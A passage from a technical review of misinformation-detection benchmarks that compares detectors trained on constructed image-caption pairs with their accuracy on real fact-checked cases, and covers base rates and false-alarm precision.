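Removing every item that can be judged from its text alone would make a benchmark less like the real world. Decorative photos are common on X, and a detector for everyday use has to judge the claims posted with them. Text-only accuracy is useful for such posts, as long as nobody presents it as skill at checking photos. Khatiwada recommends publishing every benchmark for out-of-context images with caption-only scores, including those of simple classifiers that use only length and punctuation. Khatiwada also suggests attaching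 the false captions to different photos and matching the style of true and false captions, so that the answer depends partly on the photo.

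## How well results on constructed news carry over to real cases

Developers who train detectors on constructed pairs usually test them on pairs from the same source, which measures how well a detector recognises one method of making false items. A few studies have trained detectors on constructed news and tested them on cases that fact-checkers found. Scores dropped every time, by an amount that depended largely on the kind of falsehood.

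### Eighteen sets of training data tested on Snopes cases

In 2021, Aneja and colleagues reported 88% accuracy on COSMOS. Their program judged each item by comparing the photo's two captions with each other and with the objects in the photo. But in false items, the second caption either described the photo correctly or explained why the first was wrong. For a claim about a trampoline bridge over the Seine, the second caption called the picture a design for an architecture competition. People who see such a claim online don't get the second caption with it.

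*Synthetic Misinformers* (Papadopoulos et al., 2023) therefore gave its detectors only the photo and the first caption. It trained the same kind of small network on 18 sets of constructed data, using CLIP embeddings and the same 16 candidate settings each time, so that only the training data differed. The best detector using both photo and caption was right 58.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and the best caption-only detector was right 59.1% of the time.

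The table shows, in percent, how often detectors trained on six of these sets flagged the false and the true pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy | False pairs flagged | True pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions | 52.2 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| Most similar caption in the same topic | 53.1 | 35.5 | 29.3 |
| NewsCLIPpings, merged set | 54.1 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Random name swaps (R-NESt) | 55.7 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
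| Name swaps between similar pairs (CLIP-NESt) | 56.9 | 32.2 | 18.3 |
| CLIP-NESt plus similar mismatched pairs | 58.1 | 41.9 | 25.6 |

Training on similar captions instead of random ones nearly tripled the share of false pairs that the detector caught, but it also nearly quadrupled the false alarms. Mostly, the detector was flagging more pairs of both kinds. A detector that scored 77.1% on the NewsCLIPpings test pairs likewise flagged about half of the true COSMOS pairs and about half of the false ones. Name swaps separated true from false pairs somewhat better, and the combination in the last row did best.

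All the scores are low, but the order of the rows is less certain, because with 1,700 test pairs chance can move an accuracy by about two points either way. COSMOS also makes the detectors look worse than they are, because about two fifths of its false items are false claims with a loosely related photo. Training a detector to spot mismatches between photo and caption would not help it much with those.

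### The VERITE training comparison

VERITE excludes such items, and detectors must label each remaining one as true, mismatched or miscaptioned. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained detectors for this test in 2023. The mismatched training pairs always came from NewsCLIPpings, while the source of the miscaptioned examples varied. The figures are percentages of correct labels, and guessing would give about 33%.

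| Miscaptioned training examples | All pairs | True | Miscaptioned | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NESt | 47.7 | 79.0 | 19.2 | 44.8 |
| CLIP-NESt | 47.7 | 64.5 | 35.2 | 43.2 |
| CHASMA-D | 49.0 | 81.7 | 13.0 | 52.5 |
| CLIP-NESt and CHASMA-D | 52.1 | 70.7 | 33.4 | 52.2 |

The 9.2% gain the paper reports from adding CHASMA-D to the CLIP-NESt swaps is relative. The detector labelled 44 more of the 1,000 pairs correctly. It got 21 more true pairs and 29 more mismatched pairs right, but 6 fewer miscaptioned pairs.

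This is odd, because CHASMA-D consists of news photos with false captions and should have helped most with miscaptioned images. A detector whose only miscaptioned training examples came from CHASMA-D recognised just 13% of the miscaptioned images in VERITE. The likely reason is that the false captions in CHASMA-D are Reddit titles, while the researchers rewrote those in VERITE to read like the true ones. A detector that had learned to associate a Reddit style with falsehood would not have that cue in VERITE.

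### LAMAR and captions written by a model

The best results so far for miscaptioned images in VERITE, without web evidence, come from the 2025 paper that introduced "MisCaption This!", the training set of false captions written by LLaVA. Its detector, LAMAR (Latent Multimodal Reconstruction), tries to work out what the photo's original caption was like. CLIP first embeds the photo and the caption. One network uses these embeddings to predict the embedding $\hat C^t$ of the photo's true caption, and another classifies the pair using the photo, the given caption and the prediction. Both networks train together on the sum of two errors:

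$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_d + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(C_i^t - \hat C_i^t\right)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the classification error, $K$ is the number of training pairs, and $C_i^t$ is the embedding of the true caption. If the given caption is far from the predicted one, the pair is probably false.

On the true and miscaptioned pairs in VERITE, where guessing gives 50%, LAMAR scored 66.0% after training on the LLaVA captions in "MisCaption This!", 61.2% after training on name swaps and 59.8% after training on CHASMA-D. Three older detectors that Papadopoulos and colleagues retrained for comparison also did best with the LLaVA captions, by three to six points. On VERITE's true and mismatched pairs, LAMAR scored 76.3%, down from 84.7% on NewsCLIPpings.

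With all three labels, it reached 54.2%. Training on the LLaVA captions instead of CHASMA-D raised the share of miscaptioned images it recognised from 18.1% to 58.6%, but lowered the share of true pairs it recognised from 89.6% to 58.6%. Overall, it classified about ten more pairs correctly per 1,000.

The 66.0% is weaker evidence than it looks. The caption-only model trained on CHASMA-D in the 2023 study had already scored 64.8% on the same pairs. In a simpler version of LAMAR, accuracy was 63.8% when the prediction network used both photo and caption, and 63.2% when it used only the caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues had also made four versions of "MisCaption This!" and kept the one that gave the best results on VERITE, so VERITE was not a fully independent test.

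Their comparison of training-data variants is more informative. They trained two of the older detectors on 28 variants of the data, made with four prompts and seven limits on caption length, and measured accuracy on held-out LLaVA captions and on the real cases in VERITE. Across the variants, the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.29 for one detector and −0.17 for the other. With 28 variants, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but a useful benchmark should produce a strong positive one. Choosing the variant with the highest accuracy on the LLaVA captions would not have given the best one for real cases.

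### From one benchmark to another

A 2026 study by Sharma and Patil measures how much of what detectors learn applies only to the benchmark they were trained on. They trained 225 classifiers on each of MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews and VLDBench, using different combinations of image encoder, text encoder, classifier and method of combining the inputs. They tested each classifier on the other two benchmarks without further training. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

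| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| MiRAGeNews | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| VLDBench | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Classifiers transferred best between MiRAGeNews and MMFakeBench, though still poorly. Both datasets contain pictures made by Midjourney and other generators, and the classifiers relied heavily on the pictures. Training on VLDBench helped little on the other datasets. Training on MiRAGeNews led to the highest score on a dataset's own data, but an AUC no better than chance on VLDBench, which Rothermel and colleagues list as a collection of real claims.

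Choosing better components helped much less when models were tested on a different benchmark from the one they were trained on. SigLIP, the best image encoder, beat CLIP by 1.8 points of precision on the same benchmark but by only 0.2 points on a different one.

*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) describes a detector trained on 100,000 NewsCLIPpings pairs and also tested on real cases. It splits a post into small claims and compares each with evidence from the web. It judges separately whether the post is false and whether the evidence is sufficient, and can decline to give a verdict. Its reported accuracy was 91.5% on NewsCLIPpings, 77.4% on VERITE and 86.4% on XFACTA. The VERITE figure counts both kinds of false pair as one class, so always answering "false" would score 66.2%. A simpler detector with the same embeddings and evidence scored 89.4%, 72.0% and 81.0% on the same three datasets.

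Some of these numbers can't be right. On a test with equal numbers of true and false items, accuracy $p$ determines macro-F1 almost completely:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{p - d^2}{1 - d^2},$$

where $d$ is half the difference between the accuracies on the two classes. If $p$ is 0.864, then $d$ can be at most 0.136, and macro-F1 can't fall below 86.1%. Ni reports 85.2% for XFACTA, and the pair of figures for NewsCLIPpings breaks the same rule.

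The results on declining to answer are also hard to believe. SAFE-MR was wrong on about 22% of a diagnostic set in which Ni removed, added or falsified evidence. Ni reports an error rate of 8.5% after setting aside the fifth of the items that SAFE-MR ranked as least reliable. If both figures are right, SAFE-MR was wrong on about three quarters of that fifth, which is much worse than chance. The drop from NewsCLIPpings to VERITE agrees with the other studies, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

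### Which falsehoods carry over

The 2023 VERITE study can be used to compare detectors' results on each training set's own test with their results on real photos and captions. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of detectors that had to choose between two labels.

| Training data | Its own test data | VERITE, true or mismatched | VERITE, true or miscaptioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings (matched by caption) | 84.3 | 72.0 | 54.6 |
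| R-NESt | 91.2 | 67.2 | 58.6 |
| CHASMA-D | 94.3 | 52.0 | 58.4 |

The detectors trained on NewsCLIPpings and R-NESt did better on mismatched pairs than on miscaptioned images. Both seem to have learned to notice when a caption fits its photo poorly, although R-NESt contains no mismatched pairs and swaps names in captions, which resembles miscaptioning. A random name often makes the fit visibly worse, as does moving the caption to another photo. A false date under the Glastonbury photo hardly affects the fit, so both detectors would probably accept it. MUSE failed on miscaptioned images for the same reason, even though it had web evidence.

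The detector trained on CHASMA-D showed the opposite pattern and was close to chance on mismatched pairs. CHASMA-D gives each photo a false caption chosen for its similarity to the photo or to the true caption, so the detector probably learned to rely less on how poorly a caption fits its photo and more on writing style.

Even the better result for mismatched pairs may not hold on real cases, because the researchers built those pairs in VERITE by searching for similar photos. A real equivalent would be the accurate report about the Rafale with a picture of a MiG-29. The COVE study found that the detector AITR scored 93.5% on NewsCLIPpings but only 52.6% on 5Pils-OOC, which contains false captions that circulated in public. None of these experiments tests enough mismatched pairs from public circulation to settle whether the better result holds.

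Detectors of manipulated images carry over better when the new images were edited with software similar to that used for the training images. HAMMER was trained on face edits made with older programs and did no better than chance on the newer edits in T-IMPACT. Sharma and Patil's results fit the same explanation, but their benchmarks also differ in topic, text length and the share of false items, so differences in software can't account for all of the loss in performance.

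### What each kind of benchmark offers

| | Constructed from news | Collected from real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Size | up to about a million false pairs | mostly 1,000 to 5,000 items, 25,000 in VERITAS |
| Certainty of labels | it is certain that a program changed the pair, but not that the result is false | people judged the false claims, but true items often come from elsewhere |
| Control over difficulty | high, for example a replacement place 25 km or 2,500 km away | very little |
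| Realism of motive and language | low, since a rule or a model picks the falsehood | high, until researchers rewrite the captions |
| Freshness | possible to rebuild from this week's news, though the popular sets use old articles | needs constant collection, and models may already know the facts behind new claims |
| Languages | mostly English, but possible wherever there is online news | up to 54, with English and the countries of active fact-checkers over-represented |
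| Cost | about two seconds of computing per LLaVA caption | about three and a half minutes per COSMOS test item |
| Loss over time | more than a quarter of the source articles were gone when researchers built TamperedNews | no retrievable original post for more than half of the fact checks at one stage of VERITAS |

The best argument for constructed data is that it can isolate one ability. A researcher who wants to know whether a system can tell Brussels from Antwerp needs many pairs that differ only in the place, and fact-checkers will never supply them. Constructed data also takes little time and computing power to produce. LLaVA generated 35,536 false captions in 18.3 hours on one graphics card. Because the process is automatic, anyone can apply it to new articles when the old ones disappear or end up in a model's training data.

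The case for real collections is that people who want to mislead don't follow the recipes used to construct test examples. They choose a subject that angers their readers, and often keep most of the true story but change the date. The weak correlations in the LAMAR study show that researchers who rely on constructed tests alone can spend years improving a score that has little connection with performance on real cases.

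Real cases can also be unfair tests, because a model may already know the evidence. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* tested six language models on 901 claims that fact-checkers published in the last three months of 2025, after the stated end of the training data for the four models that have one. Models could still produce much of the fact-checkers' evidence from memory for 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model and the measure. Many new claims repeat old ones or conflict with long-established facts. Such claims raised macro-F1 by up to 11 points. An automatic filter screened out claims whose evidence a model could recall, and no model reached 56% on the claims that passed it for all six. That set is harder than average by design, and the models, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, have newer successors. The filter also makes mistakes. Under two of its three measures, it agreed with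 human judges on about 76% to 82% of a sample.

Constructed data suits training, which requires many examples and can tolerate some wrong labels. About a quarter of CHASMA's false pairs were unusable, yet adding its smaller version, CHASMA-D, to the training data improved results on VERITE. Real cases are better for testing, because a test needs fewer items but they must be realistic and correctly labelled.

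Choosing between versions of the training data requires a third set, also made up of real cases and separate from the training and test sets. In 2023, Papadopoulos and colleagues decided against using real cases for such choices because COSMOS and VERITE were too small to divide. They later chose a version of "MisCaption This!" by its results on VERITE, so VERITE was no longer a fully independent test. A larger collection such as VERITAS could supply both the selection set and the test set.

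Training on constructed news may also be unnecessary for some purposes. GPT-4o did well on XFACTA with web search and a careful prompt, and Xiao and colleagues had not trained it on any constructed pairs. Training data still matters for small detectors that must check many posts with little compute. *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (2025) adapts the detector to new material during testing, since developers can't retrain it for every new source.

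### What a half-and-half benchmark hides

Most of these benchmarks contain about as many false pairs as true ones. False pairs almost certainly make up a much smaller share of a newspaper archive or an ordinary social media feed. This difference hardly matters for comparing detectors, but it determines whether a detector is usable in practice.

Papadopoulos and colleagues report that the detector AITR correctly classified 93.3% of the true pairs and 93.3% of the false pairs in NewsCLIPpings. If, for illustration, 1 in 100 of 10,000 pairs were false, a detector with the same accuracy would correctly flag about 93 false pairs and wrongly flag about 663 true ones.

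| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pairs | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| True pairs | 663 | 9,237 | 9,900 |
| All pairs | 756 | 9,244 | 10,000 |

Only 93 of the 756 alarms are right, or about 12%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of false pairs, $s$ the share of them that the detector flags and $c$ the share of true pairs that it accepts, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}.$$

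On a half-and-half benchmark, $\pi$ is 0.5 and the same detector is right in 93.3% of its alarms. Its alarms are less reliable when only 1% of pairs are false, because there are then 99 times as many true pairs as false ones, and even a small error rate on the true pairs produces more alarms than the false pairs do.

The outcome is much worse with AITR's error rates on VERITE, where it flagged 7.7% of the true pairs, 69.2% of the mismatched pairs and 13.0% of the miscaptioned images. If the 100 false pairs were all mismatched, about 8% of the flagged pairs would be false. If they were all miscaptioned, fewer than 2% would be, which is barely better than picking pairs at random.

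The scores a detector gives individual pairs are misleading in the same way. If a detector trained on equal numbers of true and false pairs gives a pair a 90% chance of being false, the odds are 9 to 1. Where only 1 pair in 100 is false, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the chance is about 8%. A newsroom that displayed the 90% beside an article would be accusing a reporter on very weak evidence.

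Such a detector can still help choose what a person should check first. In the NewsCLIPpings example, a fact-checker who reviewed the 756 flagged pairs would find 93 of the 100 false ones without looking at the other 9,244. Automatic labeling or deletion requires far fewer false alarms. For half of the flagged pairs to be false, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 true pairs while still catching 93% of the false ones.

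AUC doesn't depend on what share of the pairs are false, but it averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of the true pairs. The share of false pairs that a detector catches when it flags only 1% of the true ones is a better measure of its practical value.

Small benchmarks can't measure a low false alarm rate well. VERITE has 338 true pairs, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms, and one more or fewer would change the rate by a third. The merged test set of NewsCLIPpings has 3,632 true pairs, and any newspaper archive can provide more. But those pairs show only how often a detector would raise false alarms on professional news. Testing a detector meant for social media would require ordinary true posts, including those with decorative photos.
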